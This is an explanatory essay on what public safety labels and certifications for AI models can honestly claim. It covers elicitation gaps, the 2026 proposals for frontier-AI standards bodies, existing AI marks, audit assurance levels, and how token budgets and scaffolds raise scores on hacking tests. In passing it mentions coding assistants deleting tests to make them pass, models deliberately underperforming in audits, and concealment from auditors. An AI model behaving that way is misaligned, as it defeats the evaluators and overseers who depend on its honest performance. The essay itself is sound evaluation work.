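# What a Public Safety Label on an AI Model Can Honestly Claim

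## What a safety label claims, and why AI models are hard to label

A safety label is a public statement, on or beside a product, about how safe the product is, such as the mark on the base of an electric kettle. An AI model, the trained program inside a chatbot or coding assistant, could carry a label such as a seal on its download page, a grade on a scale, or a short table of test results. Some labels are only the seller's own claims. Others are certification marks, which sellers use under license from a certifier, a body that checks products against written requirements.

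Labels exist for readers who cannot do the checking themselves. Someone buying a kettle has no equipment for measuring stray electric current, and someone choosing an AI model for a hospital has no laboratory, no test questions about biological weapons and probably no time to study the developer's technical report. Both rely on somebody who had the equipment and time to check. Because readers accept a label's claim on trust, whoever drafts it has to ask how much trust the checks behind it justify.

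### The six parts of the claim

"This model is safe" is too vague to confirm or refute. A checkable claim has six parts: the object, the property claimed for it, the test, the passing threshold, the certifier who vouches for the result, and the date.

| Part | Electric kettle | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One design, sold under one model number | A named version, with or without its filters and tools |
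| Property | Current leaking to metal that a user can touch | For example, how much it could help with a cyberattack |
| Test | Run the kettle hot and read a meter | Set the model tasks, with some chosen amount of effort |
| Threshold | A limit in milliamperes, from a published standard | No agreed figure |
| Certifier | A test laboratory | The developer, a government institute or a hired evaluator |
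| Date | Matters little while the design stays the same | Matters a great deal, because methods of getting more out of a model keep improving |

Most of this never fits on the label. The kettle's mark is a few millimetres of moulded plastic, and it works because anyone can look up the rest in a public standard. No such standard exists yet for a mark on an AI model, so readers would have nowhere to look up what the mark leaves out.

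### Why a kettle is easier

Leakage current is the small current that escapes through a kettle's insulation. To measure it, a tester runs the kettle hot and connects its touchable metal to a meter through a circuit with roughly the electrical properties of a human body. A second laboratory testing another kettle from the same production line will get close to the same number. The result hardly depends on the tester's skill, because a better tester cannot get more current out of a sound kettle. The engineers who write the standards can also work out the bad conditions in advance, such as damp or too much power, and require tests under those conditions.

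Nobody can draw up that list for a language model, because it accepts any text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the fiftieth possible inputs of just ten tokens, and real inputs run to thousands of tokens. This count somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, since similar inputs usually get similar answers and testers can test a sample. But the inputs that matter most for safety are often the exceptions, such as an odd wording that gets a model to answer a request it refused a moment earlier.

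The other difference is that a model's result, unlike a kettle's leakage current, depends on how much effort goes into the test. A model does more when it is given better instructions, extra tools or more computing power. A certifier who prints only one result has therefore also chosen, perhaps without noticing, a level of effort.

### What testers measure

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to. A model that finds a software flaw on its fortieth attempt, using a debugging tool, has that capability, even though nearly every casual user would have seen it fail.

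A model's propensity is what it tends to do of its own accord in a given setting. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a broken program pass its tests, the assistant may fix the program or delete the tests. How often it deletes the tests is a propensity, and it can differ between settings.

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from using a model's capabilities for harm. One example is a filter that blocks answers about growing a dangerous virus. That knowledge is still in the model.

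A label saying that a model "does not help people make biological weapons" might mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it has the knowledge but tends to decline, or that a filter blocks the answer. These are different properties. If the model lacks the knowledge, removing the filter won't supply it, though further training could. A model that tends to decline may stop doing so under different instructions. A filter offers no protection once the developer has published the model for download and users run it on their own machines without the filter. A label that doesn't say which of these properties its certifier tested has not really named what it certifies.

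Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full capability in a test. A tester might reword the question, allow a hundred attempts instead of one, or train the model further on similar problems. Testers also commonly adjust the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps, and the token budget, which is the amount of text the model may read and produce in one attempt.

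The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a test measured and what more or better effort would bring out. Suppose one team gives a model a set of hacking tasks with no tools, and it completes 20% of them. A second team builds a good scaffold, and the model completes 50% of the same tasks. The first team's test had a gap of at least 30 percentage points, and a third team may show that the gap is larger.

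### Success proves more than failure

A capability test can prove that a model has an ability, but a model that doesn't show the ability in the test may still have it. Similarly, someone who stands beside a pool for an hour may still be able to swim. A little notation makes the reason clear.

A method, *e*, is one way of getting the model to do a task, and *s(e)* is the model's success rate with that method. The model's capability, *C*, is the highest value of *s(e)* over all the methods that a determined person has the resources to use. Testers try only some of these methods, so the highest success rate they see, *M*, cannot exceed *C*. The elicitation gap is *C* − *M*, and testers cannot determine its size from their own results.

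A genuine success therefore sets a lower bound on *C*, though testers need to check that the answer wasn't in the training data and that a faulty scoring program didn't pass a wrong one. Failures set no upper bound, but they are still evidence. If several skilled teams tried for weeks with large budgets, and the success rate stayed at zero however much they spent, it is reasonable to think the ability less likely than if one intern had tried for an afternoon and failed. But concluding that a model cannot do something because testers could not get it to do so always requires an estimate of how much better anyone else could do, and the claim should include that estimate.

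This matters more for safety labels than for labels that advertise strengths. A label saying that a model translates Finnish would rest on successes, which are strong evidence. A safety label nearly always rests on weaker evidence, that something harmful did not happen in testing. The same problem affects tests of safeguards and propensities. One break proves that a filter can be broken, but a filter that has withstood a thousand attempts may still fail on the next. A model that behaved well in every setting tested may also behave badly in another.

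Developers also have an incentive to test half-heartedly, because a weak capability test makes a model look safer than a thorough one does. A developer that wants a flattering label can stop testing early without falsifying anything. A second laboratory would soon expose a careless measurement of the kettle, but one that gets a higher score from a model may only have tried harder. There is no agreed standard for how hard the first laboratory should have tried.

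### The 2026 proposals

Certifying frontier models, the most capable models of their day, became a political issue in the summer of 2026. The US government had no settled procedure for them. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, it still stepped in twice that summer to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Within about five weeks, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a plan. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, but they disagreed about who those outsiders should answer to.

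Dario Amodei of Anthropic based his proposal for AI oversight on aviation. His essay appeared on 10 June, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Under his proposal, a government agency could block a model or pull one already released, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

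Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body for AI on 14 July 2026 (Semafor, *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight*). *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body that oversees US brokers. The new body would be under federal oversight and funded mostly by industry. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had been shown to work, a model would have to pass it to enter the US market. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter and retire those that had become too easy.

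Hassabis's answer on the test and the date is more careful than what most labels provide, but he gives no pass mark. The title his scheme would award could also badly mislead the public. An organisation would earn the title "Frontier Lab", which he expects to carry "significant prestige", by building a model that scores high enough on capability benchmarks. A customer who saw the title on a website could easily think it certified the model's safety rather than its capability.

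Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum led by the United States and modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. According to Axios, the forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. A certificate for a country or company as a whole would not show which of its models have been tested.

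By September the American plan had moved towards self-regulation. OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body derived from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

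The Authority's planned tasks are narrower than its name suggests. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, written for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 李 listed support for third-party testing before release, rules for reporting safety incidents, and a system for accrediting independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself, so the first certificates it issues may well go to auditors rather than models.

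The three companies appear to have announced no launch by early December 2026. In the meantime, six companies have signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a voluntary plan built on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They signed it at the end of September. Britain is at an earlier stage. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, is a plan for working out good practice that might later inform formal standards, and the institute says it does not want to impose requirements.

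No frontier model seems to carry a public safety mark from an outside certifier. Certification marks for AI companies and products are on sale, but a mark for a frontier model would need a broadly accepted test and threshold, and neither exists.

### Are labels worth having?

Without a safety label, buyers choose AI models by brand, price and what their colleagues use. Model cards, the technical reports that developers publish alongside their models, contain better information, but few buyers can read one critically, let alone compare two based on different tests. Buyers will not pay for careful testing they cannot see, so a developer that spends an extra month on it only loses a month to a rival that doesn't. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for defective used cars.

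A mark makes the care visible. People who buy for organisations can require it in their contracts, and developers have something to lose if the certifier withdraws it. The certifier also has to commit publicly to a threshold, which critics can attack as too low. The check behind the mark will be incomplete, as every capability test is, but waiting for a complete one would leave buyers relying on brand names indefinitely.

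But a label can also leave its readers worse off than no label would. A hospital that sees no label is aware that it does not know whether the model is safe, so it may run a trial, limit which records the model can reach, or pay an expert. If it sees a label, it may skip all of that. This is false assurance, which means confidence that a label creates beyond what its evidence supports. The risk is unusually high with AI models, because the label rests on testers not having found a problem, and readers cannot see how hard they looked.

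The market incentive can also work against safety. Once buyers prefer models with the mark, developers have reason to get it with as little effort as possible, by picking a lenient certifier or training their models towards the known tests. A careless developer with the mark could then outsell a careful one without it. For this reason, Hassabis wants the standards body to build tests that the labs have not seen.

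It is also unclear who should write the requirements. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. Axios noted that start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder than companies with ample legal and security staff. A model without a label might then look dangerous only because its maker could not afford certification.

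Much of this disagreement is empirical. It depends on what readers infer from a label and on whether certification changes what developers do. Even an incomplete test can be worth publishing if readers understand that the label makes a narrow claim as of a particular date. But if they take any label to mean the model is "safe", regardless of what it says, better testing will not fix the problem.

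## Choosing what the label is attached to: a company, a product or a model

A narrow claim needs a specific subject. Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that writes up doctors' notes. A small software firm sells the assistant, but a large AI developer supplies the language model inside it. A label could describe how the developer runs its business, how the finished assistant behaves, or what the model can do. All three labels could carry the words "AI safety", but the hospital would learn something different from each.

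Whoever drafts the label has to decide whether it applies to a company, a product or a model before testing starts, because each needs its own evidence. The hospital can learn something about the developer from a record of staff training, but almost nothing about whether the assistant invents drug doses.

### What the existing marks cover

UL Solutions, an American company best known for certifying electrical goods, sells two AI marks. Its *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* outlines the first, a certificate under UL 3115, the company's requirements for products with AI in them. UL Solutions' *AI Model Transparency Marketing Claim Verification* explains the second, which rates openness. The certifier Nemko has a competing product mark, which Nemko Digital describes in *AI Trust Mark*.

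ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. According to IEC (2023), one of its two publishers, the standard suits any organisation that provides or uses AI products. CE marking is a maker's declaration that a product meets European Union law, and the European Commission's *Article 48* extends it to AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. MLCommons, an industry association, grades chatbots on their answers to hazardous requests, under the rules in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*.

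| Mark | Object | Evidence examined | Pass criterion | Not attested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 3115 certificate | One version of an AI-based product, for its intended use | Documents from the customer | UL's requirements for that use and level of risk | That the product is free of risk, or safe in other versions or uses |
| UL Verified Mark for AI Model Transparency | A maker's claim to be open about its AI | Mainly disclosures about data, architecture and user consent | UL's transparency benchmark; more than 50 points out of 100 earns a rating from Silver to Diamond | That the AI behaves safely |
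| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation's system for managing AI | Policies and procedures | The standard's requirements for setting up, running and improving that system | How any particular model or product behaves |
| CE marking under the EU AI Act | A high-risk AI system | Technical documentation and quality management | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | In many cases, that anyone but the provider checked |
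| AILuminate grade | A bare model or a whole system | Answers to 12,000 unpublished prompts per language | Five grades, most of them relative to a reference system | Safety in longer conversations, or from hazards outside 12 categories |
| Nemko AI Trust Mark | A product with AI inside | Documents about how the maker developed it | Seven criteria, from risk management to cybersecurity | The model's accuracy or bias, which Nemko does not test |

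Of these six, only the AILuminate grade depends on an outsider asking the AI questions. The other five rely mostly on paperwork, which isn't obvious from their names.

A buyer who sees UL's name will probably expect laboratory testing. When UL Solutions launched the service, it promised "testing and assessments" of robustness, privacy, fairness and several other qualities. But in UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), an interview from May, its chief scientist Robert Slone said that the company was delivering these services entirely through document review. He later said "we test how a system responds under different conditions". The two statements seem to conflict, unless he meant tests that customers had run themselves. Document review can still reveal that a maker has no plan for updates or nobody in charge of fixing errors, but the certifier depends on the maker's own records for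 everything else.

Slone said UL certifies a version and a use at one point in time, and does not declare AI "safe" in a broad sense. This approach works best for products with a well-defined job. The first certificates went to products that manage things like power and cooling, according to Panel Builder US's *UL Solutions Issues First Certifications Under AI Safety Testing Service*. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable "intended use" for a certifier to examine.

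The transparency mark is easier to misread. A maker could in principle earn a good rating by fully and accurately describing a model that behaves badly. Lenovo holds the top rating, Diamond, as a maker of AI-equipped computers. Because the rating comes from a safety company, a shopper could easily assume it measures safety.

ISO/IEC 42001 has a different gap. The certifier SAI Assurance's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Information Technology Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* describes it as an organisational governance standard that doesn't go into the details of specific AI applications. When MLCommons (2026) announced plans for its own risk label, it similarly argued that the standard covers procedures but provides no measurements for showing that a given model is within acceptable risk.

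CE marking can involve even less outside scrutiny. Under one of the Act's two procedures, which the German technical association VDE calls "internal control", the provider assesses its own system. An approved outside body takes part only for some systems.

AILuminate comes closest to a measurement of the AI, but most of its grades are relative to a reference system, which MLCommons builds from two of the best-scoring small open models. To earn "Good", a system must give between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable answers as the reference. If the reference failed on 2% of prompts, a "Good" system could fail on 3%, or 360 of the 12,000 prompts. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, which is less than 0.1% unacceptable answers. MLCommons warns that a good result does not mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weakness.

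MLCommons makes clear what each grade applies to by listing bare models separately from systems that include filters. Mistral Large 24.11, for example, received its "Very Good" grade with a filter on its output, and that grade does not apply to the same model without the filter.

Product certifiers can test a product as well as review its documents. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools, and combines an audit with adversarial testing. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the failures that testers look for include leaked data and unsafe use of tools.

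### The case against labelling models

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that safety depends largely on the setting in which people use a model, so a question about safety usually can't be answered until someone specifies the setting. If they are right, most safety labels on models are a mistake.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. Suppose the criminal asks a model for a polite email telling an accountant that a deadline has moved and that the new schedule is attached. An honest manager could ask for the same email. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives, so the model can't refuse the criminal without also refusing the manager.

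Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are ordinary biology questions. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading context afterwards. Counting how often a model refuses openly criminal requests is therefore a poor measure of what criminals could do with it, since they can ask without revealing their purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to be outside the model, as email scanners are.

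A model's safety depends on what it is connected to as well as who is asking. If a model writes a command that deletes every file in a folder, the command is harmless text in a chat window, but an agent that runs the model's commands automatically will delete the files.

Narayanan and Kapoor state several limits to the argument. It is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to failures such as accidents and bias. They also accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, so a model should always refuse to make it.

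The phishing example also assumes a model that writes a single email. An agent that chooses the victim, builds a fake login page and sends the message has most of the context, so a tester can reasonably check whether it refuses. The argument gets weaker as the model carries out more of the task by itself, although a careful criminal could still divide the job between several conversations.

### Why models still need labels

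*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply by Cullen O'Keefe (2024), argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. He objected to blanket statements that exclude either. There are two practical reasons to apply his view to labels.

One reason to attach the label to the model is that a single model can underlie thousands of products. If the model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, so can every one of those products, and their makers may not know. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, loosely estimate that the lightest audit they recommend, of one AI system, could cost $300,000 to $600,000. At that rate, a thousand separate audits would cost at least $300 million, largely to learn the same things about the same model.

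It makes more sense to test the model once and let product certifiers build on the result. The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found, is working towards this. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the foundation will write specifications that make evidence easier to reuse when different organisations supply the model, the infrastructure and the application.

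The other reason is that some models have no single product to certify. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), users can train the model further, connect it to new tools or run it without its filters. A certifier cannot inspect everything that people will build, but it can test the weights, and it should do so without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues likewise argue that auditors need versions without safeguards to estimate the worst a system could do.

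The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. The phishing argument shows that a model often cannot tell good users from bad ones, which is a much bigger problem for claims about safeguards than for claims about capability. If experts with a large budget cannot get a model to find a certain kind of software flaw, a criminal and a security engineer will probably both fail too, unless one of them has better tools or methods. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to track what the newest models enable attackers to do. A model label can include that kind of finding, but it cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse the model.

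### The case for assessing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues think the most important object is the developer as a whole. An auditor can be right about the system under examination and still give a misleading picture of the company's risks, which they call an abstraction error. They describe four ways to make one:

- The auditor examines the company's best-known product, while a riskier research model or a special version for one customer goes unexamined.
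- The company changes the system after the audit, perhaps by adding a tool or relaxing a filter, without changing the model.
- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do damage inside a scaffold that chains many actions together.
- The public product has good security, but the computers that store the weights do not. A thief who copies the weights can then run the model without any of the product's safeguards.

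The last of these is hard to address with a model or product label, because the weakness is outside both the model and the product. The same is true of a model that the developer uses internally and never sells.

The argument shows that a model's good test results don't justify confidence in the company, but it doesn't show that a good audit of the company justifies confidence in each model. A conscientious developer can still release a model that gets drug doses wrong, and a company label wouldn't help a hospital choose between two of that developer's models. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain work if audits became standard. The four errors are real, but this possible benefit is a reason to read the recommendations carefully.

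### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how confident readers can be in an auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a badge reading only "AAL-3" would be useless to the public and probably misleading.

AAL-1 is an audit of one system, lasting from a few weeks to a few months. The auditors have black-box access, meaning they send the model inputs and read its outputs without seeing how it works inside. They can test several versions, switch some filters off and read a limited set of internal documents, but they largely rely on what the company tells them. This is enough to find dangerous capabilities that appear in standard tests, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. It cannot rule out capabilities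 that take sophisticated elicitation to reveal, systems the company hasn't mentioned, or deliberate concealment.

At AAL-2, the auditors spend months or longer and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They have grey-box access, which includes some of the model's internal workings, and they can remove every safeguard. They also review samples of training logs and records of how the company uses its computing power, and interview staff. They repeat some of the company's own tests, look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and check that the model they tested is the one customers get. An audit at this level can expose negligence, cherry-picked results and policies that nobody follows. Its conclusions still depend on the sampled areas being typical and on the company not actively deceiving the auditors. It might cost $1 million or more. According to the January 2026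 paper, AAL-2 audits should be practical by the middle of that year, given some investment.

At AAL-3, auditors would oversee the company continuously for several years, with full access to the inner workings of every model (white-box access). They could examine any system or decision, and would follow training runs and releases as they happened. They should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, but could still miss very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment.

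AAL-4 is meant to withstand even a well-funded company that is determined to cheat. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections and check the chips for tampering. The paper suggests that assurance this strong may eventually be necessary for an agreement between the United States and China. Some gaps would remain, such as evasion techniques that nobody had thought of.

The top two levels are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. To rule out secret training, auditors have to account for a company's computing power, which is difficult to do well. The paper's plan relies on cryptographic records of how a company trained a model and, at AAL-4, on hardware that can prove what it has been running. Auditors also need ways to examine secret models without leaking them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have trialled one tool for this, OpenMined's PySyft,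 but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

A company would also have to open its safety-related messages and decisions to outsiders for years, at a cost of perhaps several million dollars a year. The paper gives dates of early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but it marks them as uncertain, and they depend on significant investment starting soon. Until then, no label can honestly claim that auditors have ruled out deliberate deception by a developer.

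### Illinois's company audits

Illinois attaches its audit requirement to the company. In July 2026 it became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California and New York have similar laws but don't require audits (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

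The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. An auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with this and related duties, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a copy with sensitive details removed within 30 days of receiving the report.

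However, the developer writes the plan, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous. The Act sets no such thresholds and does not explicitly require the auditor to test a model. A company with lax thresholds could therefore receive a clean report, while one with strict thresholds might have to explain a deviation from its own higher standard. An honest label based on a clean audit could read "An independent auditor found that this developer substantially complied with Illinois's AI safety-plan rules in 2028," whereas "Audited safe AI" would be false.

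### Matching the claim to the object

A label should be attached to the smallest object that contains everything its claim depends on. If someone could make a draft label's claim false by changing something outside the labelled object, the label should either move to a larger object or name the outside condition.

A company label can include claims about the developer's conduct, such as whether it follows its published safety plan, limits which staff can copy its weights, or reviews models before using them internally. These practices don't support a claim about how a particular model will answer.

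Claims about safeguards and propensities usually belong on a product, because both depend on filters, instructions, tools and the kind of user. The software firm in the hospital example could report how often its assistant recorded the wrong dose in a test on a stated set of consultations. If the firm later replaced the model, the figure might no longer be true, so the label has to identify the product version and the model it uses.

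A label on a model can describe what the model is able to do, as long as it states how hard the testers tried to bring out those capabilities. It can also compare models that were given the same test. It cannot support the claim "safe for hospitals", because that depends on the product and on how the staff use it. If the model's weights can be downloaded, the testers should also try training it further, since users can do that too.

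Whichever object the drafter chooses, the label should name it precisely. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* already require anyone who quotes an AILuminate grade to name the system, the language, the full benchmark and its version, and the date they looked up the result. With that information, a hospital could at least check whether the system with the good grade is the one it is about to buy.

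## Estimating what capability tests have missed

Telling readers how hard the testers tried only helps if someone has estimated how much difference more effort would make. The difference can be very large. In CyberSecEval 2, a 2024 test of hacking skills, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Project Naptime then put the same model in a better scaffold, where it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses this case to argue that testing cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

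A certifier can accept that argument and still make a reasonable estimate, because researchers have measured elicitation gaps on many kinds of task. The gaps range from almost nothing to more than 60 percentage points, so no single correction will work for every test.

### What a tester can vary

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes most of the usual ways to get more out of a finished model, and cites research suggesting that they can help as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. A tester has six main things to adjust:

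- Prompts are the instructions the model receives. Asking it to plan, or to split a task into parts, often helps because the model can build on its own intermediate results.
- Tools include a command line, a programming environment and internet access. A model that can run its code sees the error message and fixes the mistake. Without tools it has to get everything right blind.
- A better scaffold can make the model plan first and check its work before it answers, or have several copies of it criticise each other's answers.
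- Further training changes the model itself, through worked examples or rewards for success. *No Second Run* (2026) found that most models' scores rose by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in training data. The rate differed between models, so a model's score before this training is a poor guide to how far someone with the weights could take it.
- A larger token budget gives the model room to explore, check its work and back out of mistakes. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a correct solution scores the same zero as one that had no idea.
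- More attempts give more chances to succeed. If a model succeeds 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Extra attempts help most when the user can recognise a success, as a hacker can when a break-in works. They are less useful to a patient who gets 20 different diagnoses and can't tell which is right. The six factors also depend on each other. For example, a budget of 50 million tokens achieves little if the scaffold stops the model after 30 steps.

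### Which tasks reward a bigger budget

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the token budget on three generations of Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers, who all work at AISI, used five benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks. Each model tried each task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per try. In half of the tries, it received a score after each answer. When the record of its work grew too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary.

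| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical published budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
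| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets, which makes the rows easier to compare. TerminalBench gained very little because its budget rose by only about a third, and scores were still climbing when the tokens ran out. HealthBench also gained very little, even though its budget rose more than 600-fold.

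The gains varied widely between models. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread was nearly as large as the average gain. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks, so each one counted for about eight percentage points.

Feedback also increased the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, from 8.3 points to 15.5 when models were told whether each answer was right. Hackers can see whether an attack worked, so a test of hacking should normally give models similar feedback.

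HealthBench is the main evidence that more computing doesn't always reveal more ability, since all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and a model giving medical advice has no comparable check. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious, and think that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge but that the automatic grader or the scaffold may also have been the problem.

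Even on HealthBench, other kinds of effort helped, so a flat curve for one kind is weak evidence about the others. Letting a model submit more answers raised how often it reached at least a middling score by 14 points, with most of the gain coming within three submissions. This figure counts the best answer submitted. Models often followed a good answer with a worse one, so a hospital that reads only the final answer would not get the whole benefit.

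### AISI's hacking tests

Among safety questions, token budgets have made the most difference to hacking. Models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the short hacking tasks in AISI's set, and as many as 50 million for some. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The sample of tasks is large enough to show the trend but too small to establish exact success rates.

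AISI also runs a longer exercise called The Last Ones, in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, although its earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, put the figure at 14. No model finished the exercise with a budget below 30 million tokens. In the earlier paper, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no special technical skill for this.

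A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, here 80%, measured by how long a skilled person needs. For the best models in AISI's comparison, the horizon on hacking tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million. A label that gave the lower figure without the budget would understate the horizon at the larger budget by a factor of about seven.

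The 14-hour figure is a rough estimate, and the direction of the change is much more certain than its size. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the figure is an extrapolation beyond anything the models attempted.

Small token budgets cause this kind of error because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including the attacks that matter most for a safety label.

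AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit to track progress over time because comparisons between models need a constant budget, and because the best models solve so much without the limit that their horizons can't be calculated. It acknowledges that results under the limit understate what these models can do, so those results aren't suitable for a certifier to copy onto a label.

Criminals could easily afford the larger budget. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid an average of about $10 per run and never more than $60.

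### Whether stronger models need less help

It seems natural that a better model would need less help from its scaffold. If so, elicitation gaps would shrink over time and certifiers could gradually worry less about them. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered this prediction in advance and then tested it. GAIA is a benchmark of general office-type tasks that involve browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models on its two easier levels with three scaffolds:

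- a simple loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting
- a design that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater
- a design in which the model writes a full plan before it starts

The prediction held for Anthropic's models on the easiest questions. Scores with the best and worst scaffolds differed by 25 points for the small Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, the most capable. On the harder level the differences were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model depended on its scaffold at least as much as the weakest. Opus answered 56% of the questions at that level correctly with the simple loop and 84% with the three roles.

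The 28-point figure has two weaknesses. It leaves out runs that an error in Anthropic's software disrupted, and counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had somewhat different tools from the other two scaffolds, so its design may not explain the whole gap. GPT-5.5, a strong model from another company, varied by only 6 points on the harder questions.

AISI's results on token budgets also count against the prediction. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. When AISI measured time horizons at 50 million tokens per task, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper than at 2.5 million. A certifier who keeps the same modest budget from year to year will therefore miss more as models improve.

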